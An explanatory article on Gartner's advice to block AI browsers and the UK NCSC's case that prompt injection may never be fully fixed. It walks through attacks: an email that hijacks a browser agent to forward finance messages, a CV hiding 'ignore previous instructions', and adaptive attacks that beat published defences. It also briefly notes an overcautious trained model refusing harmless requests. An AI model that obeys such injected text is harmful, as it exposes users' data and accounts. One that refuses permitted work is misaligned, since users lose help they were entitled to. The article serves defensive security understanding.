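# Gartner's advice to block AI browsers and the UK cyber agency's case that prompt injection may never be fully fixed

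## What is an AI browser, and why did Gartner tell companies to block it?

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in large language model (LLM). It can answer questions about the page on screen and act on websites for the user. An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Several companies released AI browsers in 2025, and by the end of that year security specialists were arguing over whether employers should allow them.

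On 1 December 2025 Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to large organisations, told companies to block AI browsers for now. A week later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text so that an LLM processing it follows it as an instruction. The two documents are independent. The NCSC's post does not discuss browsers, and Gartner's reasons go well beyond prompt injection.

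### From showing pages to acting on them

An AI browser takes in the data from all the open tabs and uses it as context for its answers, according to Alex Lisle, chief technology officer of the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. An ordinary browser fetches and displays a page, then waits for the user to act. It also keeps sites apart, so that code on a page in one tab cannot read a bank statement in another.

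The new software has two parts. The AI sidebar is a panel in which an LLM summarises, searches or translates the page the user is viewing. The browser agent is an LLM that navigates, clicks and types on the user's behalf, often in accounts the user is already logged into. To run the agent, the browser gives the LLM the user's request and the contents of the current page. The LLM outputs a next step, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. The browser carries out the step and sends the resulting page back to the LLM. This repeats until the task is complete or the user stops it.

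Perplexity, an AI search company, released its browser Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Atlas in October. At the Atlas launch, according to Forrester's *Don’t Call It A Browser War*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman demonstrated an "agent mode" that could browse websites and use word processors for the user. Atlas also analysed the pages people visited to build a "memory" of their interests. A reviewer for Fast Company Middle East expected that this memory might one day be used for targeted advertising, and refused to sign any AI browser into email or bank accounts because a security breach there would be catastrophic. OpenAI built Atlas on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, and at first offered it only on macOS. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reported in *OpenAI都撤了，AI浏览器只剩一条窄路* that OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026.

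A small experiment in Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI browsers sneak past blockers and paywalls* shows how AI browsers differ from chatbots. The journalists asked Atlas and Comet for the full text of a nine-thousand-word, subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review*, and both browsers retrieved it. The standard ChatGPT and Perplexity interfaces could not, because the magazine had blocked the two companies' crawlers. Atlas succeeded partly because its agent looks to a website like a person using Chrome. A website that checks for AI browsers may still be able to detect them. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that a few lines of JavaScript are enough to recognise an AI browser, and that attackers could use this to pick their targets.

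### One indirect prompt injection, step by step

Because the agent works on whatever page is open, people other than the user can get text into the model. In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the system puts instructions in content that the LLM later reads, such as a web page or an email. Suppose an employee has webmail open and asks the agent to summarise the unread messages.

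1. The agent opens the messages, and the browser passes their text to the LLM along with the employee's request.
2. One message comes from an attacker. It contains a sentence meant for the machine, perhaps in text too faint for a person to see, which asks for recent messages from the finance department to go to an outside address.
3. The LLM now has a single run of text that holds both the employee's request and the attacker's. It predicts the next step from all of it. Nothing guarantees that it will treat the attacker's sentence as mere material for the summary, and in a successful attack the next step it outputs is to forward the finance messages.
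4. The browser carries out that step like any other. The employee logged in earlier, so the mail service receives a request from a valid session and sends the messages.
5. The agent finishes the summary, and the employee may notice nothing.

The attacker needed only an email address, without stealing a password or installing software. An ordinary browser would just have displayed the message as odd text. *AI browser security risks*, a blog post by the security company CyberMaxx that supports Gartner's advice, describes a similar attack in which the hostile text is in a calendar invitation and the user has only asked for a summary of the day's meetings. In another variant, attackers push fake travel sites up the search rankings and wait for agents that are booking trips.

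### What Gartner advised

Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote Gartner's report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, which only those who pay can read in full. In the public summary, quoted by TechNewsWorld, they say AI browsers could transform how people use websites and automate transactions, but warn of critical cybersecurity risks. Their advice to chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for an organisation's security, is: "CISOs must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future to minimize risk exposure." The definition of an AI browser, the separate risks and the conditions for permitted use come from journalists who quoted or paraphrased the report, and from a Computer Weekly article under Xu's byline, *Why organisations must block AI browsers*.

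The wording of the central advice varies. The title includes "for now", while the summary uses "must". Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* reproduces a passage from the trade magazine *Computerworld* in which Gartner "strongly recommends" blocking. In Computer Weekly, Xu advises blocking the browsers for now and piloting them later, when the technology is more secure and reliable. Together these describe a temporary block with no end date. The analysts based the advice partly on risks they had identified and partly on others "yet to be discovered", given how new the products were.

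Some employees were using AI browsers before Gartner advised companies to block them. Briefly's excerpt also cites figures from the security firm Cyberhaven, which reported in October 2025, the month Atlas came out, that 27.7% of organisations already had at least one user with Atlas installed. The rates were highest in technology (67%), pharmaceuticals (50%) and finance (40%). A single user is enough for an organisation to count, but in some companies up to 10% of employees were actively using Atlas.

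According to TechRadar's *Gartner advisory states AI browsers are NOT your friend*, Gartner defines an AI browser by two abilities. It lets users summarize, search, translate and gather web content with the developer's AI model, and it can complete tasks on websites autonomously, especially within logged-in sessions. This definition covers more than the two products usually named. The technology news site Thurrott, in *Gartner*, pointed out that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, already met it, and that Google was hurrying to add agent functions to Chrome. Xu, by contrast, described Edge as an attractive future option for companies that already keep their data with Microsoft. A CISO who set out to block "all AI browsers" would have had to decide alone which browsers counted.

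The report's recurring complaint is that "default AI browser settings prioritize user experience over security", a sentence that TechRadar and others quoted. According to Xu's article, many AI browsers retain usage data by default and may store information about users for long periods. Companies normally change such defaults centrally, on every machine at once. Xu advised them to teach pilot users to change the settings by hand "until centralised management becomes available", so at least some products did not yet let companies do this centrally.

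### Risks that need no attacker

Three of the risks would remain even if nobody attacked an AI browser. The most certain is the loss of data to a cloud service. To summarise a page, the browser has to give it to the model, and many AI browsers offer no way to run the model on the user's own machine, so page content, browsing history and open tabs often go to the developer's servers. ITdaily's *Gartner* notes that this happens even when the user wants only a summary or a translation. An employee who asks for a summary of a news article while a payroll system is open in another tab may also send out payroll data. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), a commentary hostile to the advice, quotes Gartner as calling the resulting loss "irreversible and untraceable".

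AI browsers send data outside the company as part of how they work, and no critic disputed this. The harm depends on what data the developer keeps and whether it trains models on it. In *Gartner Recommends Blocking AI Browsers*, a post for the data-security vendor Forcepoint, Bryan Arnott notes that the exposure is not too different from what companies already face when staff use ChatGPT. With an AI browser, though, users no longer have to choose which text to send, as they do when they paste it into a chatbot.

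Gartner also warned about the agent's own mistakes. An LLM that reasons badly can fill in a form wrongly, and one with access to a company's purchasing system can order the wrong office supplies or book the wrong flight. Gartner presented these as scenarios, not recorded incidents, but the products of the time made them plausible. Reporters who tested AI browsers for a month, including Atlas and Comet, found occasional bugs and failures on seemingly simple requests, according to Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren’t Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025). The Fast Company Middle East reviewer got Perplexity's agent to fill a grocery cart, but at other times the agent got stuck for no clear reason.

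The analysts also expected employees to give the agent work that is "mandatory, repetitive, and less interesting", and gave the annual cybersecurity course as an example. In this case the agent does what the user wants, and the problem is the request itself. The company then records the employee as trained, even though they have learned nothing about phishing or the other topics in the course.

### Risks that need an attacker

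Gartner called indirect prompt injection "the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers", as quoted by Security Boulevard. It was concerned that an attack could cause a "rogue agent action", such as a payment or data transfer the user never requested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the risk as injection "via rogue agents", which reverses cause and effect, since the injected text is what makes the agent go wrong. The same article cites research from the weeks before Gartner's report. SquareX, a security company, had named prompt injection among the architectural weaknesses of browsers like Comet and Atlas. Cato Networks had described "HashJack", in which the attacker adds hostile text to the web address of a legitimate site. Even though the page itself is trustworthy, the AI browser may return misinformation or a phishing link, or leak the user's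 data.

Phishing, the older danger, uses sites that imitate real login pages to collect passwords. Attackers can lead agents to these sites just as they lead people, and Xu warned that criminals could then use the stolen corporate credentials to gain initial access to a company's network. An agent gets less supervision because the employee may be doing something else while it navigates.

Xu also cited ordinary software flaws. Days after Atlas launched, researchers found a critical vulnerability that could have given outsiders access to user accounts. Such flaws are common in new software and developers can patch them, so they are a better reason for a delay than for a lasting ban.

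Some of the risks Gartner describes don't involve an attacker, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection wouldn't prevent the data flows, the wrong flights or the skipped training. In the passage Infosecurity Magazine quotes, the analysts wrote that "eliminating all risks is unlikely" because agents would keep taking erroneous actions. They were describing unreliable reasoning, while the NCSC's claim is about an attack.

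### When Gartner would allow an AI browser

The report did not call for an absolute ban. Arnott reports that, for organisations with a higher tolerance for risk, the analysts paired each of five critical risks with steps to reduce it. The first step is to assess the back end, the AI service behind the browser. A company that finds the service's security unacceptable should stop employees from downloading or installing the browser. If the service passes, employees still need to learn that anything they view could be sent to it, and that they should not have highly sensitive material open in a tab while they use the sidebar or the agent.

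The assessment is difficult. Will Tran of Spin.AI, a security vendor, told TechNewsWorld that developers of proprietary models will not let customers audit the model's workings, its training data or how it processes prompts. A company can read the contract and the privacy terms but must trust the developer about the rest. Xu's suggestion to experiment only with tools from suppliers the organisation already trusts is probably the practical answer.

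For companies that go ahead, Xu's conditions in Computer Weekly are fairly specific:

- Choose pilot users who understand AI well, and give them low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications.
- Have them watch the agent as it navigates, and stop it at once if it behaves unexpectedly.
- Turn off data retention, so that the developer cannot use the company's searches to improve its models, and delete stored histories and memories regularly.
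- Decide deliberately whether the browser may connect to Gmail, Outlook or other company applications.
- Write the prohibited uses, security training among them, into the acceptable use policy.

Blocking email guards against the attack described above, because an agent with no access to the mailbox cannot forward what is in it. It also rules out one of the tasks people most want an agent for. Techzine's *Gartner warns that AI browsers put security under pressure* reports that the analysts considered measures like blocking email functions or preventing storage insufficient without extensive risk analysis, strict policies and continuous monitoring. Even then, they expected the list of permitted applications to stay short while the work of managing it grew. They added that organisations with low risk tolerance may need to block AI browsers "for the longer term".

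It is unclear how long that might be, because press accounts disagree about a phrase that circulated with the report, "years, not months". Thurrott reports that it will take that long even to understand the potential risks. According to AllMind's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*, an automated digest of Computerworld's story, Gartner instead expects enterprise-grade controls to take years to mature. Neither prints the sentence in full. Thurrott's account is more reliable because it puts the phrase in quotation marks, while AllMind only paraphrases, but that does not settle which reading is correct. If AllMind's is, a CISO could watch for the missing controls and lift the block when they arrive, whereas if Thurrott's is, the controls might arrive before anyone knew whether they covered the right dangers.

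## Why does the UK's cyber agency say prompt injection is not like SQL injection?

On 8 December 2025 the NCSC, the branch of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on computer security, published a blog post for security professionals titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The agency's technical director for platforms research, named only as David C, wrote it. He had noticed that many colleagues with a background in web security took prompt injection for a new form of SQL injection, an old attack on databases. He calls the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be fixed completely, and people who expect the same of prompt injection will build systems that depend on a complete fix.

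The name "prompt injection" comes from a comparison with SQL injection. In May 2022, someone posting as @himbodhisattva asked whether "the equivalent of sql injection" would work on services built on the LLM GPT-3, and called it a prompt-injection attack (Willison, 2025). Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, independently arrived at the same term that September. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, he called SQL injection the "obvious parallel" and hoped the same fix would work for both (Willison, 2022).

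### How a database closes the hole

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the database executes it as part of a command. Suppose a website shows customers their account balance. The program takes the name from the form and pastes it into a query, adapted here from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit group that works on software security:

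```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

An attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` in place of a name. The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as SQL:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, so the database returns every customer's balance. In Willison's own example, a hostile username deletes the whole table of users.

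A parameterised query fixes the structure of the command before any user input arrives:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The database treats this as a complete command with a gap for one value. The program passes the name separately, and the database uses it only as that value. If the attacker types the same text as before, the database looks for a customer named `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody.

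Parameterised queries work even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the database never interprets the input as SQL. OWASP strongly discourages relying on escaping, in which the program tries to neutralise dangerous characters such as quotation marks, because it cannot guarantee to stop every injection. Willison (2025) argues that the guarantee matters because a defence that worked 99% of the time would have left no system with a relational database safe. With parameterised queries, he notes, a developer who makes a mistake can correct it and be fully protected again.

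### Why an LLM has no such gap

David C's example of prompt injection is a recruiter's system that gives an LLM each candidate's CV after an instruction to score whether it meets the requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the LLM to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the LLM complies, the attack looks just like SQL injection, because text supplied as data has acted as an instruction.

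In a parameterised SQL query, a question mark holds the place for the user's input, and the database treats that input as a value, not as a command. An LLM prompt has no equivalent placeholder. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'", and the model uses both the recruiter's sentence and the candidate's sentence to predict it. The developer can write "the CV starts here" above the CV, but that line is just more text used in the same prediction.

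*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the model's first step, which converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "approve" gets the same embedding whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it, so the model has to infer from context which of them to obey. A database can store a name without interpreting it, but to score a CV, an LLM has to process its sentences, including the hidden one.

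Researchers have tried to make LLMs separate instructions from data. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) gave an LLM separate inputs for the prompt and the data and trained it to follow only instructions in the prompt. Attacks written by hand then succeeded less than 2% of the time. An automated attack, which uses the model's gradients to search for effective strings, still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%. Chen and colleagues describe the system as "not yet fully secure".

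Zverev and colleagues went further and changed the model's architecture. They rotate the embedding of every data token by a fixed amount, so "approve" in a CV has a different embedding from "approve" in an instruction. Averaged over several models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The software applies the rotation, so an attacker cannot forge it by typing. But unlike a database, the model still has to learn from examples not to obey rotated tokens, and it learns this imperfectly.

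### How firm the conclusion is

David C hedges his main claim, calling it "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. In his summary, he gives this "a good chance". He also limits the diagnosis to current LLMs. Elsewhere he writes more bluntly that the risk "can't be mitigated", though he presents this as something he would argue.

The hedges are appropriate. Without a built-in boundary, nothing in an LLM's design guarantees that it will ignore the candidate's hidden line, but a future model might still be reliable enough in practice, or a future architecture might supply a boundary. But a guarantee that might arrive later is of little use to someone deciding what to build now.

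David C had been moving towards this view since at least August 2023, when he wrote in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology" and that there were "as yet" no surefire mitigations. Willison had already become less hopeful by April 2023, when he added a note to his original post calling parameterised prompts "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of LLMs.

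### Detecting, training and marking

The post names three approaches from current research: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and marking for the model which text is data. David C objects that each tries to "overlay" a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have it.

Detection is the weakest defence if it means searching for known phrases. A filter can block "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can rephrase it endlessly. The wording of an attack isn't always suspicious, either. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account is harmless when the user makes it and an attack when it arrives in a document. Classifying the request therefore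 requires knowing who wrote it. Using a second LLM as the detector adds another model that an attacker can fool. Willison's 2022 post includes an attack that also tells the detector to report that no injection took place.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used training to make a model resist prompt injection. They ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from third parties such as web pages. They put hostile instructions in training examples and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as though it had never seen them. The model became much more robust, even against some kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests. They note that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would resist injection but be far less useful, because many of those instructions are legitimate.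 So the model has to judge each case, and an attacker can try to mislead it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds rather than by its role label.

The work on marking that David C cites is the paper by Hines and colleagues, who were at Microsoft. They tested three methods:

- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the document and tells the LLM to obey nothing between them.
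- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between all the words of the document, so that "approve this CV" becomes "approve^this^CV".
- **Encoding** converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which capable LLMs can read.

In experiments by Hines and colleagues, marking cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. The models dated from 2023, and the attacks were simple attempts to make the LLM reply with a single keyword. The researchers advise against using plain delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them too. But David C writes that even wrapping outside content in XML tags, a form of delimiting, can help.

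Hines and colleagues explain the limits of marking through a comparison with telephone networks. Early networks carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Engineers moved the tones to frequencies that speech rarely reaches, which ended accidental interference, but people who could play the right tone still got free calls. Engineers fixed this by sending the control signals over a separate channel. Hines and colleagues suggest that marking is like the change of frequency, and that today's LLMs have no straightforward way to add the separate channel.

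David C argues that the three approaches still lower the odds of a successful attack, but that a system should not depend on them to rule one out. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports him as arguing that they are "doomed to failure", but later in his post he recommends marking data.

### The confusable deputy

David C instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 article about an incident at the computing company Tymshare. Customers there ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing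 file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the customer did not. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", the company and the customer, and had no way to keep their authority separate. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

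This works because the compiler's code has one routine for writing statistics and another for writing debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. An LLM has no such routines. When it outputs a command to forward an email, it has predicted that command from everything in the prompt, and no line of code records whether the user or a stranger was behind it. This may be why David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable". Programmers can fix the classical deputy, but he thinks that with an LLM they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it causes.

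### What the NCSC tells developers to do

The recommendations fall into four steps, which David C aligns with ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard on baseline security for AI systems. The first is awareness. Many, but not all, courses on building AI systems cover prompt injection. Security teams and the managers responsible for the risk also need to know that no product will remove the risk entirely.

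He treats secure design as the most important step. Once an LLM can call tools, the designer should assume that a successful attacker can do whatever those tools allow. Protection therefore has to come mainly from deterministic safeguards, which are rules in ordinary code that hold whatever the LLM outputs. He points to two 2025 papers on such designs, and to a simpler rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's.

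Wallace and colleagues describe an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. The employee asks it to read the latest message, in which Bob suggests meeting at ten and then orders the assistant to forward the entire inbox to his address. Without the rule, the attack can succeed, as it did in the earlier webmail example.

With the rule, the program around the LLM keeps track of whose text the LLM has read. While it has read only the employee's request, it can use all three functions: read, send and forward. Once it has read Bob's message, it can do only what Bob could do. Bob can write to the employee, but he cannot open the employee's inbox or send mail from it, so the program refuses any further calls to those functions. If Bob's order leads the LLM to output a command to forward the inbox, the program does not run it. The LLM can still write a summary for the employee. Bob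 might manage to distort that summary, but this would do much less harm than forwarding the inbox.

Under this rule, the employee can no longer just tell the assistant to "read Bob's message and reply with a time that suits me", because the assistant would be replying after reading Bob's message, so someone would have to approve the reply. A strict version would also need a fresh run of the LLM for each stranger's message, since Bob has no right to see what the others wrote. The program also could not safely restore the employee's privileges while Bob's text was still in the prompt. David C does not work through these cases. He simply advises keeping privileged tools away from an LLM that is processing email from random outsiders.

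The rule limits an LLM's privileges according to who wrote the text it is processing. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* restates it as giving an LLM no more privileges than the parties "interacting with" it, which could obscure that point. In the email case, a reader could take this to mean the employee, who is allowed to forward the inbox, and under that reading the attack would succeed.

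The third step is to make attacks harder, with data marking and similar techniques. Some vendors offer tools that lower the risk, but David C advises buyers to beware of any that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer those whose makers understand how they reduce it. The last step is monitoring, which relies on attackers usually needing several tries. A company that logs the LLM's inputs, outputs and tool calls may notice a run of failed calls while someone is still refining an attack. An attack that works the first time would leave no failed calls to notice, so monitoring cannot replace the limits on what the LLM may do.

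If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". His examples differ in how much harm an attack could do. A fooled CV screener puts an unsuitable candidate in front of an interviewer, who will probably notice. His 2023 post describes a bank's assistant that can move money. An attacker sends the customer a transaction with an injection hidden in the reference. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the LLM reads the reference and sends their money to the attacker. A bank could still offer an assistant that answers questions about spending if it could not make payments.

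### The history David C expects to repeat

Security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had dealt with the risk. A decade of break-ins and data leaks led to better defaults, and he writes that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites". Companies are now adding generative AI to most of their applications, and he warns that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" if they do not design those applications with prompt injection in mind.

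"Rarely" is optimistic. MITRE, the American non-profit that catalogues such flaws, ranks SQL injection second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. The list covers software in general and does not count affected websites, so SQL injection may well have declined on the web. But it remains a serious problem nearly thirty years on, and developers have had a complete fix for much of that time.

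The precedent of SQL injection is more worrying than David C's short history suggests. SQL injection declined as developers adopted parameterised queries and tools that use them by default. Developers have no equivalent to adopt against prompt injection, though better defaults could restrict what a hijacked LLM can reach.

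## Has later evidence borne out the claim that prompt injection may never be fully fixed?

People who call prompt injection unfixable may mean that nothing can guarantee an LLM will ignore an attacker's text, that attacks will keep succeeding often, or that nobody can build a secure system around an LLM. David C makes the first claim. His advice to limit what an LLM can do only makes sense if secure systems are possible.

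Later evidence supports the claim that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. But attack success rates have fallen a long way in Anthropic's published tests, and researchers have designed systems that stay secure on narrow tasks even when an attacker fools the LLM. An agent that browses freely is much harder to secure this way.

### Can the model alone give a guarantee?

The best experimental evidence came out two months before the NCSC's post. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two mainly to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model.

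Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or with attack software that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues let the attackers adapt. In each round, an attacker writes candidate injections, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write better candidates. The team ran this loop with several kinds of software, and also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. The software got these results against the ten defences for prompt injection:

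| Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to follow only the prompt | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
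| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts an LLM from a dummy task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The first two had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks. Spotlighting is Hines and colleagues' marking technique, but Nasr and colleagues describe a version that uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against. The result is therefore weak evidence about datamarking or encoding. StruQ, which had partly withstood an earlier automated attack, now failed completely.

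Many successful injections looked like routine office instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless text. On a subset of scenarios that both the search software and human attackers attempted, the software succeeded in 69% and the humans, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the detector tests, the detector's own confidence scores. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not what resources a criminal would need to break it. Their results are strong evidence against any guarantee that a defence will hold, but a poor guide to how often attacks on real users succeed. They also note that, in computer vision, training produced meaningful robustness when researchers generated new attacks during the training.

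OpenAI tried something similar with its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks after the NCSC's post, describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train an LLM to attack the browser's agent. The attacking LLM could test an injection on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's full reasoning and revise the injection before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders, and it hoped this advantage would let it find attacks first.

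In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacking LLM plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, follows the instructions in it and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against attacks its software had found and gave it to all Atlas users.

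The post contains no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so readers cannot tell how much it helped. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This admission is more credible because the company had a browser agent to promote and little reason to exaggerate the weakness, but it is still a forecast.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, looked for a mathematical proof. They imagine an ideal observer who examines part of an LLM's internal representation and guesses whether it came from trusted instructions or untrusted text. If the two are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

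P = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It runs from 0, when they have the same distribution, to 1, when they never overlap. The error disappears only at 1. Because trusted and untrusted words share embeddings in an ordinary LLM, TV is below 1 at the model's first step. For deeper layers, where the surrounding words have changed the representation, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. They add that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour for every possible encoding of the same text.

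This rules out certainty but sets no minimum error rate. If TV were 0.9998, the observer would be wrong once in 10,000 guesses. The property they prove impossible to guarantee is also narrower than resistance to prompt injection. It requires that a model's decisions about tools and refusals stay the same when someone re-encodes the same text, for instance in base64. On their strictest reading of "the same text", a model that followed every hidden instruction in every encoding would meet this requirement. The theorem is consistent with David C's conclusion but doesn't quite establish it.

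Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that block untrusted text from influencing decisions about tools. Such a model would be the strongest challenge to the NCSC's premise if it withstood adaptive attackers. Zverev and colleagues' rotated embeddings were a step in that direction, though some injections still worked. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists further ideas, such as blocks of data that the model cannot treat as instructions and attention mechanisms that track where text came from. It presents them as directions for research and notes the unsolved problem of making such labels more than "merely decorative".

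In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. They base this on the record of such defences, first in computer vision and now in LLMs.

### How low have attack success rates fallen?

A model may resist nearly every attack even if it can't guarantee that it will resist them all. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported testing browser agents against an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards around the model. By July 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5's browser agent across 129 test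 scenarios.

Later models continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test included.

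Much of the protection comes from safeguards rather than the model. In an article that covers Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, VentureBeat reports a 31% hijacking rate for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. The result of zero for Opus 5 probably includes the effect of safeguards, since The Decoder describes near-immunity in Anthropic's "own software". Another company that built a browser on the same model could not assume the same result.

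Zero successes in 129 scenarios also doesn't mean zero risk. If each scenario is an independent trial, an agent that falls for 1% of attacks would still get a perfect score about 27% of the time. If that agent then met 100 hostile pages, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would be about 10%.

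Repeated attempts usually add less than this sum predicts, because real attempts are not independent. An attack that has failed once against a model will often fail again, and some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

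VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a single score for a model is a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks in a browser.

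Attackers can also benefit when attempts depend on one another. Work by Nasr and colleagues shows that people who study their failures improve their later attempts. Someone who finds an injection that works can use it on everyone with the same browser. A low average rate could then mean long quiet periods and an occasional day when many companies lose data at once.

Attack success rates after repeated attempts have fallen too. The Decoder reports that in another Gray Swan test, which allowed 15 attempts, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This suggests that developers can make real progress against prompt injection.

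Progress against one form of prompt injection does not always extend to another. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their prompts. When a browser fetches a page, the software can label the text as coming from a tool. When an employee pastes a supplier's email into the chat box, it arrives as part of the employee's message, and the model can judge it only by its wording. Digital Matters found no figure for the size of this regression.

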